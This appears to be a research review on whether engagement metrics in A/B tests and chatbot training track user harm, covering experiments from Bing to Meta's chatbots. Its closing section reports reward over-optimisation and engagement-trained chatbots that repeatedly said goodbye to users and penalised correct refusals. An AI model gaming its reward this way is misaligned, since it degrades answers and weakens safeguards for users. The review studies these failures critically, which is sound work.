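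| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | Search sessions per user up for three days | Sessions down, significantly so after almost two weeks |

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality corrections. The corrections that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, and anyone judging by those measures would have removed the corrections for everybody. Cunningham and colleagues report that only a much longer comparison showed that the group had become less active.

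The Bing experiment is the best documented of the four. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes how Microsoft split 2.2 million users into two groups for 47 days in early 2011. One group got the normal search results and the other got results from an older, worse ranking algorithm. For example, a search for "yahoo email" normally returned the right page first, but the older algorithm returned Yahoo's home page, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

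Over the first three days, the people with worse results had more search sessions each than the other group, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number then fell, but the cumulative drop took almost two weeks to become significant. By the end, they had used Bing on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the other group, a small but statistically significant difference. They used Bing slightly less often but didn't seem to abandon it any sooner.

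A team could have reached the right conclusion without waiting longer by using the same logs to measure the share of successful searches, in which the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. That share fell straight away. The early rise in sessions was too small to be significant, so a careful analyst would have drawn no conclusion from it. The number of different queries per session was much more misleading. It rose from 3.57 to 3.66 on day one, a highly significant increase, because people had to rephrase their searches to find what they wanted. A team that counted queries as engagement would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion by the first evening.

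Cunningham argues that engagement captures how people react in the moment, which may explain why reversals cluster around quality. People can judge jokes and pictures on the spot, so engagement is a good measure of their quality. It is a poor measure for factual claims, because readers click the most intriguing headline whether or not it is true, and find out later if at all. Publishers who don't care about the truth also have more headlines to choose from than honest publishers, who are limited to true ones, so the most clickable headlines are disproportionately false.

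Chatbot answers often have the same problem, because the effects of bad advice can take weeks to appear. Many changes to chatbots, such as making them more accurate, cautious or agreeable, affect the quality of their content. The finding that reversals are rare comes mostly from feeds, search engines and streaming services, and it covers many changes unrelated to quality. It may therefore not hold for the changes that matter most for a chatbot's safety.

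There is also less evidence for "rare" than the number of experiments suggests. The workshop participants said that systematic public evidence is scarce, mainly because long experiments are expensive. Teams usually stop an experiment early if the effect is very large, especially if it is obviously bad. Archives of long experiments therefore contain few very bad results, and they provide more evidence about whether good early results last than about whether bad ones do.

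Goodhart's law also applies to relationships found in archives of past experiments. One participant gave the example of a team that finds, across its old experiments, that engagement at seven days correlates with engagement at 60 days. The team then starts sending people a notification every seven days. This raises engagement on day seven, but for a reason that was absent from the old experiments, so the team can't use the old relationship to predict engagement at day 60.

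### How little an archive can say when the outcome is noisy

Netflix's outcome was easy to measure because the company could record it for every member every day. Outcomes like profit are much harder to measure precisely. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied an archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies from Zalando, an online fashion retailer. The proxies were supposed to track a north-star metric, which was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. The median experiment had 2.25 million customers in each group.

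Even with groups that large, most of what the archive recorded about profit was noise. The effects that a company measures differ from one experiment to the next, partly because some changes really work better than others and partly because of luck in which customers land in which group. Reliability is the share of this variation that is real:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(\tau)}{\operatorname{var}(\hat{\tau})},$$

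where $\tau$ is a change's true effect and $\hat{\tau}$ is the measured one. For profit it was 0.104, so about 90% of the variation was luck. The uncertainty range around this estimate includes zero, which means the data can't rule out that it was *all* luck. Most of the proxies were much easier to measure, with a median reliability of 0.759.

The archive was also much smaller than it looked. When an analyst fits a line through a cloud of experiments, the ones with unusually large effects on the proxy largely determine its slope. Let $d_k$ be the distance between experiment $k$'s effect on the proxy and the average effect. The effective number of experiments is then

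$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^4},$$

which equals the real number if all the distances are the same size and falls towards one if a single experiment dominates. At Zalando it was about 10 for the median proxy. For 88% of the proxies, the most influential experiment was one of the same two.

Provenzano also measured the problem of shared luck, which affects any archive that measures the proxy and the outcome on the same customers. The observed relationship between them across experiments is the sum of two parts:

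$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{\tau}^x, \hat{\tau}^y) = \Sigma_{12} + \Omega_{12},$$

where $x$ is the proxy and $y$ the north star. $\Sigma_{12}$ comes from the true effects and $\Omega_{12}$ from luck that the two measurements share. To see how much $\Omega_{12}$ matters, Provenzano simulated experiments in which no change had any effect, and launched a change whenever the proxy improved significantly. For the median proxy, the launched changes appeared to raise the north star by 0.83 standard errors, although the true effect was zero. When one half of the customers determined the launch and the other half measured the benefit, the apparent gain disappeared.

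The same thing happened with the real experiments. Provenzano ranked the proxies on some experiments, then compared the ranking with how much the north star metric rose in other experiments when each proxy triggered a launch. The ranking's correlation with the results was 0.56 when the same customers supplied both the trigger and the result. It fell to 0.25 with different customers, so more than half of the apparent success came from chance variation that the trigger and the result shared.

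Provenzano finds that estimating the shared luck and subtracting it can make the choice of proxy worse. Suppose proxy A is truly better than proxy B, with a $\Sigma_{12}$ of 1.0 against 0.8. Individual customers' values of A also follow their profit more closely, so A has more shared luck, 1.0 against 0.4. The raw totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared luck perfectly reduces the gap to 0.2, but the uncertainty that comes from having few experiments is as large as before, so telling A and B apart equally reliably takes 16 times as many experiments.

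In simulations modelled on the Zalando archive, the uncorrected correlation ranked 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, compared with 64% for a method that removed all the shared luck. This result depends on the fact that proxies in the archive that correlated with profit across customers also tended to correlate with it across experiments. Provenzano notes that other researchers expect the opposite, because clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases even though customers who click more also buy more. A company interested in harm could not safely assume that its own archive follows Zalando's pattern.

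Harm may be about as hard to measure as Zalando's profit. Take the invented chatbot from the previous section, with 89 serious harms expected among 100,000 users. If changes to the product typically raise or lower that rate by about 5%, their true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.0045 percentage points. The standard error of a measured effect, with 100,000 people in each group, is about 0.0133 points. The reliability is therefore

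$$\frac{0.0045^2}{0.0045^2 + 0.0133^2} \approx 0.10,$$

almost exactly the figure for Zalando. With a million people in each group it would rise to about 0.53. A company that counted every harm in every test would still need very large groups, a very large archive or both to find out which of its quick metrics tracks harm.

### Predicting the result before anyone uses the product

Meta has taken the idea of a proxy a step further and tries to predict engagement before any user sees the new version. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe the method, which Meta uses for a chatbot assistant that can hold long conversations and use tools. A test of a new version takes seven days and needs a share of the users, so teams can't test every candidate they produce. The method helps them pick. It has four steps:

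1. **Learn what brings people back.** Meta took logs of past conversations and recorded whether the user returned for a new session within six hours. It then trained a classifier, built on a language model, to predict this from the conversation and the assistant's reply.
2. **Score each candidate on the same cases.** Meta cut 4,832 real conversations off at a point where, according to another language model, the next reply could make a real difference. Each candidate writes its own next reply, and the classifier scores it. The raw score is the candidate's average minus that of the current version.
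3. **Convert the score into a prediction.** The raw score isn't in units of weekly engagement, so Meta used past experiments to fit a formula that is. It has the form $\hat{\Delta} = d\sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k z_k$, where the $z_k$ are four facts known before the test, the $\beta_k$ are their weights and $d$ adjusts for the test's length. One of the four is the raw score, and another is whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability than the current version.
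4. **Make a call or abstain.** A computer redraws the test cases at random 10,000 times to see how much the prediction varies. If nearly all the predictions are above zero, the method calls an increase in engagement, and if nearly all are below zero, a decrease. Otherwise it makes no call.

Li and colleagues compared the calls with the results of real A/B tests, in 489 comparisons between a candidate and a control from 27 experiments. The fairest check uses the last 113 comparisons, from eight experiments that Meta ran after it had fixed the formula. They summarise accuracy with a number called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of calls that the A/B test confirmed with a significant effect in the same direction. Recall is the share of significant effects that the method called correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean:

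$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{calls} + \text{significant effects}}.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The A/B tests found 68 significant effects in the 113 comparisons. The full method predicted 75 significant effects and got 58 right, so its F1 is $116/143$, or 81.1%. The raw score alone predicted 72 and got 24 right, for an F1 of 34.3%. It also predicted the wrong direction 31 times, which the full method never did.

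That looks like a triumph for the method, but the improvement comes almost entirely from one kind of comparison:

| | Comparisons | F1, raw score | F1, full method | Wrong direction, raw score | Wrong direction, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different capability tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |

When the candidate and the current version came from different tiers, the raw score nearly always predicted the wrong direction, and the full method corrected this mainly because it took the tiers into account. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, a version of the formula that used only the tier difference reached an F1 of 97.8%. Within a tier, the full method was only 3.7 points better than the raw score, and Li and colleagues say this gain could be due to chance. Meta uses the method mostly to choose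 between training checkpoints and between system prompts, and most of those comparisons are within a tier.

An F1 of 66.7% is still useful for deciding what to test next. Of the 42 calls the full method made within a tier, the A/B tests confirmed 25 and found no clear effect for the other 17. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the method had an F1 of 72.4%, against 46.7% for the best of five other automatic evaluators at Meta. Meta made every prediction before the experiment began, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose how to analyse all these results, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes.

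The classifier had learned which replies tend to precede a quick return in ordinary use, yet across tiers it gave higher scores to the models that people used less over the following week. Li and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that people sometimes return within six hours because the first answer was bad and they have to ask again, as Bing's users searched more when the results got worse. A relationship that held across conversations reversed when the model changed, much as a correlation across patients can mislead doctors about a drug's effect.

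Li and colleagues warn that the method's target "is not user welfare." A six-hour return counts the same whether the user came back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, and tuning a system to this target can reward needlessly long conversations. They say Meta should use the predictions only to decide which candidates to test first, and should rely on A/B tests and human judgment to decide what to launch.

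Deciding what to test still has large consequences, though. If a team has ten candidates and can test only three, the other seven never reach users, and nobody learns whether they would have helped. A version that is better at getting people to end a late-night conversation and go to bed would probably score badly on six-hour returns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could discard candidates that would have helped people. They can't say how often, because they have results only for candidates that Meta tested. They also have no separate results by language, country or type of user. A change that helps a small group a lot could get a low score because it barely affects average engagement.

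### Engagement checked against engagement

None of these studies includes a harm as an outcome, so they don't show whether people who keep using a product come to harm. Netflix used two weeks of an outcome to predict two months of the same outcome. Meta used returns within six hours to predict engagement over a week. The long-run outcomes in the four reversals were measures of activity, and Zalando's outcome was profit. Together, the studies are good evidence that a company that wants people to keep using its product can learn a lot from a short test, unless the change is mainly about quality.

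One argument is that harm eventually shows up in retention, because people leave products that hurt them. The best support for this view is Facebook's experiment with fewer quality corrections, in which people liked the worse feed for a month but were using it less after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that many workshop participants believed similar corrections increase long-run retention.

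But the corrections that had the biggest effect in that experiment dealt with clickbait and ad farms, which waste people's time and annoy them. Cunningham separates such low-quality content from "sensitive" content, such as abuse, hate speech, nudity and extreme partisan politics. Long-run retention tends to rise when platforms show less low-quality content, but it often falls when they show less sensitive content. If that is right, a platform that chose changes by their effect on retention would often reject those that reduce abuse, even if it could predict retention two years ahead perfectly.

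Cunningham offers little public data for the claim about sensitive content and doubts the one academic study cited for it, but platforms' spending fits the claim. According to Cunningham, content moderation often makes up about 5% of their total costs, although it typically changes retention by 0.1% or less. Platforms evidently have other reasons to moderate, including a sense of duty and pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press.

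Platforms can measure some harms directly in the same experiments that measure use. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can alter how many people say they have experienced harassment. But effects on wellbeing or political polarisation are usually too small for an experiment of typical size and length to detect.

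## Field experiments that measured both use and harm

A few large field experiments have measured both how much people used a product and some aspect of harm or health. None of the four described here involved a chatbot. Three changed what people saw on social media or a video app, and one changed which women got a phone call from a health programme. The link between use and harm differed among them. The health programme can only help women who listen to it, whereas late-night use of the video app was itself the problem. In the two social media experiments, use and harm could change independently.

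### When listening is the route to benefit

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly recorded voice message about health. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers phone some women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, an AI system that chooses whom to call.

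Each week, SAHELI classifies a woman as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as "not engaging" otherwise. A model uses her background and listening history to estimate how likely she is to move between the two states, with and without a call from a health worker. The system then ranks the women by how much future listening a call would add, and health workers phone the ones at the top.

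The first trial had 23,003 women and lasted seven weeks. Listening fell in every group, but it fell 32% less in the group with SAHELI's calls than in a group with no live calls (p = 0.044). Calling women in rotation reduced the drop by only 5%, which could easily be chance. In a later trial of 9,000 women, with six weeks of calls, an improved version of SAHELI reduced the drop by 31% and the older version by 10%.

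These trials measured only listening. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attempt to link the calls to health knowledge, reported encouraging trends but no statistically significant results. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tried again with 34,453 women, randomly split into two halves. Over 11 weeks, health workers made one call to each woman SAHELI picked from the first half. The researchers also ran SAHELI on the second half, without calling anyone, and used the women it would have picked as a comparison group. Over the next eight weeks, listening rose by 3.6% among the women picked for a call and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group.

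Months later, interviewers asked 701 women who had answered the call and 850 comparison women about their health. The interviewers didn't know which group each woman was in. Three answers stood out in the first two of the trial's three cohorts. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Answer | Comparison women | Women who took the call | Difference in points (95% interval) |
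|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | +6.2 (0.5 to 11.9) |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | +4.9 (−0.7 to 10.4) |
| Baby weighed at least 2.5 kg | 76.6% | 83.6% | +7.0 (1.9 to 12.1) |

Only two of the survey's more than 20 questions showed a statistically significant difference, and about one would do so by chance alone. This is too weak to support Verma and colleagues' conclusion that more engagement translates directly into better health behaviour. The third cohort showed no clear differences, which Dasgupta and colleagues plausibly attribute to women in that cohort already listening more.

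The result on birth weight is also odd. The researchers present it as a test of whether mothers know their baby's weight, but 99% of mothers in both groups said they did. An answer counted as correct only if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more, so a mother who correctly remembered a lower weight was marked wrong. The difference between the groups may mean that babies in one group were heavier, or that the groups differed from the start.

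That second possibility is plausible because the treated group included only women who had answered a health worker's call, while the comparison group included women who might not have answered one. People who answer such calls may be more likely to take their supplements. The call itself could also have helped directly, without any extra listening. The effect on listening is well established, but the evidence that listening affects health is only suggestive, even in a programme built around it.

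SAHELI also selects women by a proxy, how much more they will listen if they get a call. If the women who most need advice respond least to a call, SAHELI will tend to pass them over.

### A bedtime message that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. The app recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, and the researchers analysed data on 100,000 people from each group.

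Like most such apps, this one gives every available video a score for each user and shows the videos with the highest scores. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a small bonus $b$ to the score of the reminder videos for people in the campaign:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b.$$

The bonus stopped as soon as a reminder appeared in the person's feed. About 18% of the campaign group had at least one reminder in their feed, compared with 2% of the control group.

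The campaign group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. during that week, and 2.18% more overall. The published standard errors give 95% intervals of about 13.9% to 15.6% for night use and 1.8% to 2.5% for total use. These intervals are too narrow because they treat each person's eight days as independent, but even counting the eight days as a single observation would widen the interval for night use only to about 12.5% to 17%. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

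Luo and colleagues think the app's recommendation algorithm turned the reminders into a lesson about what people like:

1. Before the campaign, the algorithm rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them. Since they rarely saw any, it had little chance to find this out.
2. The bonus put a celebrity video in their feeds.
3. Some of them responded well to it, and the algorithm treated this as evidence about their tastes.
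4. It then showed them more entertainment of related kinds, and they stayed on the app longer. This continued after the bonus had ended.

The changes in people's feeds fit this account. Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while cars and books took up smaller shares. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video algorithm doesn't rank, didn't change.

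But the experiment randomised the reminders, not the algorithm's learning. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than that of games. Luo and colleagues expected the biggest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point in that direction, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. A better test would show the reminders to two groups and stop the algorithm from learning from one group's reactions.

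The effect is also surprisingly large. If the whole increase came from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their night use nearly doubled. Whatever the reason, the campaign failed at its goal, but a team that judged it by engagement would have called it a success and released it to everyone.

Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or wellbeing. Late-night use is a sensible proxy for lost sleep, but some of the people who stayed on the app might have been awake anyway, so this experiment can't show how much sleep anyone lost.

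### Less hate and less use

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment run with an Indian app similar to TikTok, which the study calls TipTop. The app normally picks posts to suit each user. Starting in February 2023, it gave about two million randomly chosen users a feed of randomly picked posts instead, while a control group of about six million kept the normal feed. The experiment lasted until the end of the year, and the main results cover its first month. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version and used an automatic classifier to find "toxic" posts, focusing on hatred of India's Muslim minority.

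On average, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts (about 14 a month instead of 19) and shared 20% fewer. They also spent 35% less time on the app, about two and a half hours less over the month.

Some of the fall in toxic sharing came from people using the app less, and some from the change in what it showed them. Kalra's averages allow a rough split. The total number of posts viewed fell by 14%, to 0.86 of its normal level. Since toxic views fell to 0.73, the toxic proportion of what people viewed must have fallen to $0.73/0.86 \approx 0.85$. Toxic shares fell only to 0.80, so people shared more toxic posts for each one they saw, by a factor of $0.80/0.73 \approx 1.10$. Together,

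$$\underbrace{0.86}_{\text{less use}} \times \underbrace{0.85}_{\text{different feed}} \times \underbrace{1.10}_{\text{changed behaviour}} \approx 0.80.$$

Lower use and the different feed contributed about equally to the fall, while the change in people's behaviour made it smaller. Kalra's own estimate of the change in behaviour is larger, at 18%. The estimates can differ because an average of many people's ratios needn't equal the ratio of the averages. Kalra also splits the fall differently, measuring lower use by posts shared instead of posts viewed. In that version, the different feed contributes most, and the change in behaviour more than offsets the effect of lower use.

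Kalra concludes that people have fairly fixed tastes and seek out the posts they like. Sharing clearly did not fall in proportion to viewing (p = 0.002). But people rarely used the search tool to find posts, so they may not have been seeking them out. Habit could produce the same pattern, for example if someone kept forwarding one hateful post a week to the same group chat. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and was large enough to rule out changes of around five percentage points.

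The effects varied with how much toxic content users had seen before the experiment. Among the fifth who had seen the most, random feeds reduced the number of toxic posts viewed by 49%, toxic posts shared by 34% and total posts viewed by 23%. These users also reported spending more time on other apps, where Kalra couldn't see what they viewed or shared. Among the fifth who had seen the least, random feeds raised the number of toxic posts viewed from 10 a month to about 13, but these users didn't share more toxic posts. The total number of posts they viewed held steady, so a usage dashboard would have shown little change despite the increased exposure.

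The 35% loss of time also doesn't measure the effect of removing hate alone. The experiment removed all personalisation, so people who came for cricket or devotional songs also got a worse feed. Removing only the toxic posts might have reduced time much less, but TipTop was unwilling to target particular kinds of post because it feared accusations of political bias.

### Less polarisation at little cost in time

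The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did make more targeted changes, and the researchers didn't need the platforms' cooperation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited people in the United States to install a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 presidential election. Its 9,386 participants were those who kept the extension for at least a week, and the researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

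- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected people from both parties to value.
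- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On average, the alternative feeds lowered it by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.051. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale shrank by about 1.5 points. These effects are small, but the extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

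The feeds that made people slightly less hostile to the other party had no detectable effect on wellbeing, measured by how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.040 to +0.034. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content that they thought was bad for the world. The index of these experiences fell by 0.038, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.062.

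The algorithms differed, at least in their estimated effects. In this table, negative numbers mean less polarisation, a worse experience or less time. The 95% intervals in brackets are again calculated from the published standard errors.

| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) | Time on the three platforms (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 (−0.55 to 0.04) |
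| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 (−0.34 to 0.23) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 | +0.013 | +0.06 (−0.17 to 0.30) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.30 (−0.59 to −0.02) |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | −0.016 | −0.03 (−0.36 to 0.30) |

Only Add News and the version that moved toxic posts down clearly reduced polarisation, but the study was too small to show that they reduced it more than the other three. Most of the worse experiences came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", or that the algorithms needed user testing.

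Time spent across the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day from an average of about 8.7, with an interval from a loss of 0.40 minutes to a gain of 0.03. Likes, shares and other actions showed no clear change. The experiment supports a modest version of the title's claim because it found no definite loss, but it can't rule out a loss of more than 4%, which would be very large by most platforms' standards.

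Results differed by platform. Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. They don't know why time on X rose. These figures are supposed to cover all five algorithms, but they match the results for the two "bridging" algorithms alone almost to the third decimal place, so they may have been mislabelled. In a simple average of the five separate estimates, time on X rose by only about 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. Among people who had used X for no more than five minutes a week, total time on the three platforms clearly fell.

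The five algorithms give no support to the idea that making a feed less divisive must reduce its use. The two that reduced polarisation most barely reduced time spent, while the two that reduced it least reduced time spent the most. However, this comparison has only five data points, each with a wide interval, and all five share one control group.

### How use and harm moved in the four experiments

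| Experiment | Use | Harm or benefit | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAHELI | More listening | Some signs of better health behaviour | More use, probably less harm |
| Sleep reminders | More use, especially at night | More of the late-night use the campaign was meant to reduce | More use, more harm |
| Random feeds on TipTop | Much less use | Fewer toxic posts viewed and shared | Less use, less harm |
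| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | No clear change overall | Slightly less polarisation, no change in wellbeing | Harm fell without a clear change in use |

A company that took higher use as a sign of safety would have been right about SAHELI and wrong about the sleep reminders and TipTop's random feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, it would have missed the improvement. These results fit the argument that whether higher use comes with more or less harm depends on what a change does. SAHELI's calls led women to hear more advice that ARMMAN had good reason to think was useful. The sleep reminders apparently helped an algorithm find more videos that people would stay up to watch. The random feeds made TipTop worse at finding anything people wanted to see, including hateful content.

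The harm measures in these studies are themselves largely proxies. Luo and colleagues measured time on an app instead of sleep, and Kalra counted posts that a classifier had flagged. The other two studies relied on survey answers. All four measured something closer to harm than retention is, but none recorded an injury, a diagnosis or an act of violence as an outcome.

### From feeds to chatbots

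The chatbot most like SAHELI would be a narrow product that delivers a tested programme, such as a course of exercises for insomnia. If a trial had already shown that the exercises work, getting more people to finish them would be reasonable evidence of benefit. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed content of this kind, so SAHELI's results provide little evidence about it.

The feedback in the sleep experiment relies on an algorithm that keeps learning from each user. A chatbot whose model stays the same between releases can't learn in quite this way, although one that remembers past conversations may still adapt to what keeps a person talking. Training a later model on users' conversations could also create a slower version of the same feedback. Anyone testing a break reminder in a chatbot should therefore keep measuring after the reminders stop.

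The TipTop users who viewed the most hateful content reported spending more time on other apps. People can leave a chatbot just as easily, and a user who gets a refusal from one may ask another the same question. The company's logs would show fewer dangerous conversations whether the user had given up or switched to a less careful chatbot. To find out which had happened, the company would have to follow people outside its own product, as Kalra did with a survey.

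Harm is also harder to count in a chatbot than in a feed. A classifier can label each post in a feed before and after a change, but counting bad chatbot replies the same way would miss harms that build up over many conversations.

Measuring average wellbeing can also miss harm. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's interval for wellbeing rules out an average drop of more than about 0.04 standard deviations, which is impressively precise for an outside study. But suppose a change to a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse off by two standard deviations, a severe decline, and did not affect anyone else. The average would fall by 0.002, and an experiment 20 times as precise would barely detect it.

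## What happens when models are trained on engagement or approval

Companies can use a metric to train a model as well as to compare finished versions of a product. Each round of training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Chai Research and Meta have both trained models this way with real users, but neither reported whether those users ended up better or worse off. Most of the evidence about harm comes from experiments with simulated users.

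### From user behaviour to a reward

Users react to very few replies. On Meta's chatbot, only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, as Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Training needs a score for every reply, so companies usually build one in three steps:

1. They log conversations, along with what the user did after each reply, such as writing again or tapping a heart.
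2. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict that behaviour from the conversation and the reply.
3. They use its predictions to change what the chatbot says. In best-of-$n$ selection, the chatbot writes $n$ replies and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the company adjusts the chatbot itself so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.

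Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on examples that people liked or disliked. Either way, training reinforces whatever tends to come before a positive reaction, whether that is a correct answer, a compliment or a goodbye.

### Selecting for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test by Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers further trained GPT-J, a small language model, on novels and had it generate four replies to each message. They used a reward model to choose which reply to show. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer.

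The researchers also followed new users for 30 days to compare three reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
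| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the true values in the lower two rows could easily be equal. But a team that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the reward model that improved retention least.

Chai wanted its chatbots to be entertaining, and the study measured no harm, so the higher retention could come from enjoyment, dependence or both.

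### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model at Meta. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Meta then tested them on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
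| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The automatic safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The 9.7% gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart because people often give one as they leave. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas critics of engagement metrics expect such metrics to produce chatbots that end every answer with a question.

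Refusals were a more serious problem. Users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where emotional dependence is also the biggest worry.

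### How far a model can follow a reward

The repeated goodbyes are a mild case of over-optimisation, in which a model's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse by the standard the reward was supposed to represent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking its gold score.

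To measure how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probability of an answer $y$ under the new model, $\pi$, with its probability under the original one, $\pi_0$:

$$K = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the change in the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \;\text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

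Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors offset that benefit. Both curves rise to a peak, then fall. With best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain is gone at twice the peak distance with best-of-$n$, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would not have known when to stop.

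Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues also show that if the reward model's errors were just well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward but never fall. The fall they observed suggests that optimisation produces answers that the reward model badly overrates, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

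Nie and colleagues report that Meta ran into this problem with the twelfth version of its social chatbots. A reward model based on user traffic rated that version better than the previous one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but a reward model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The A/B test could catch the failure because it measured engagement, which fell by 2.9% in depth and hardly changed in breadth. Meta now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

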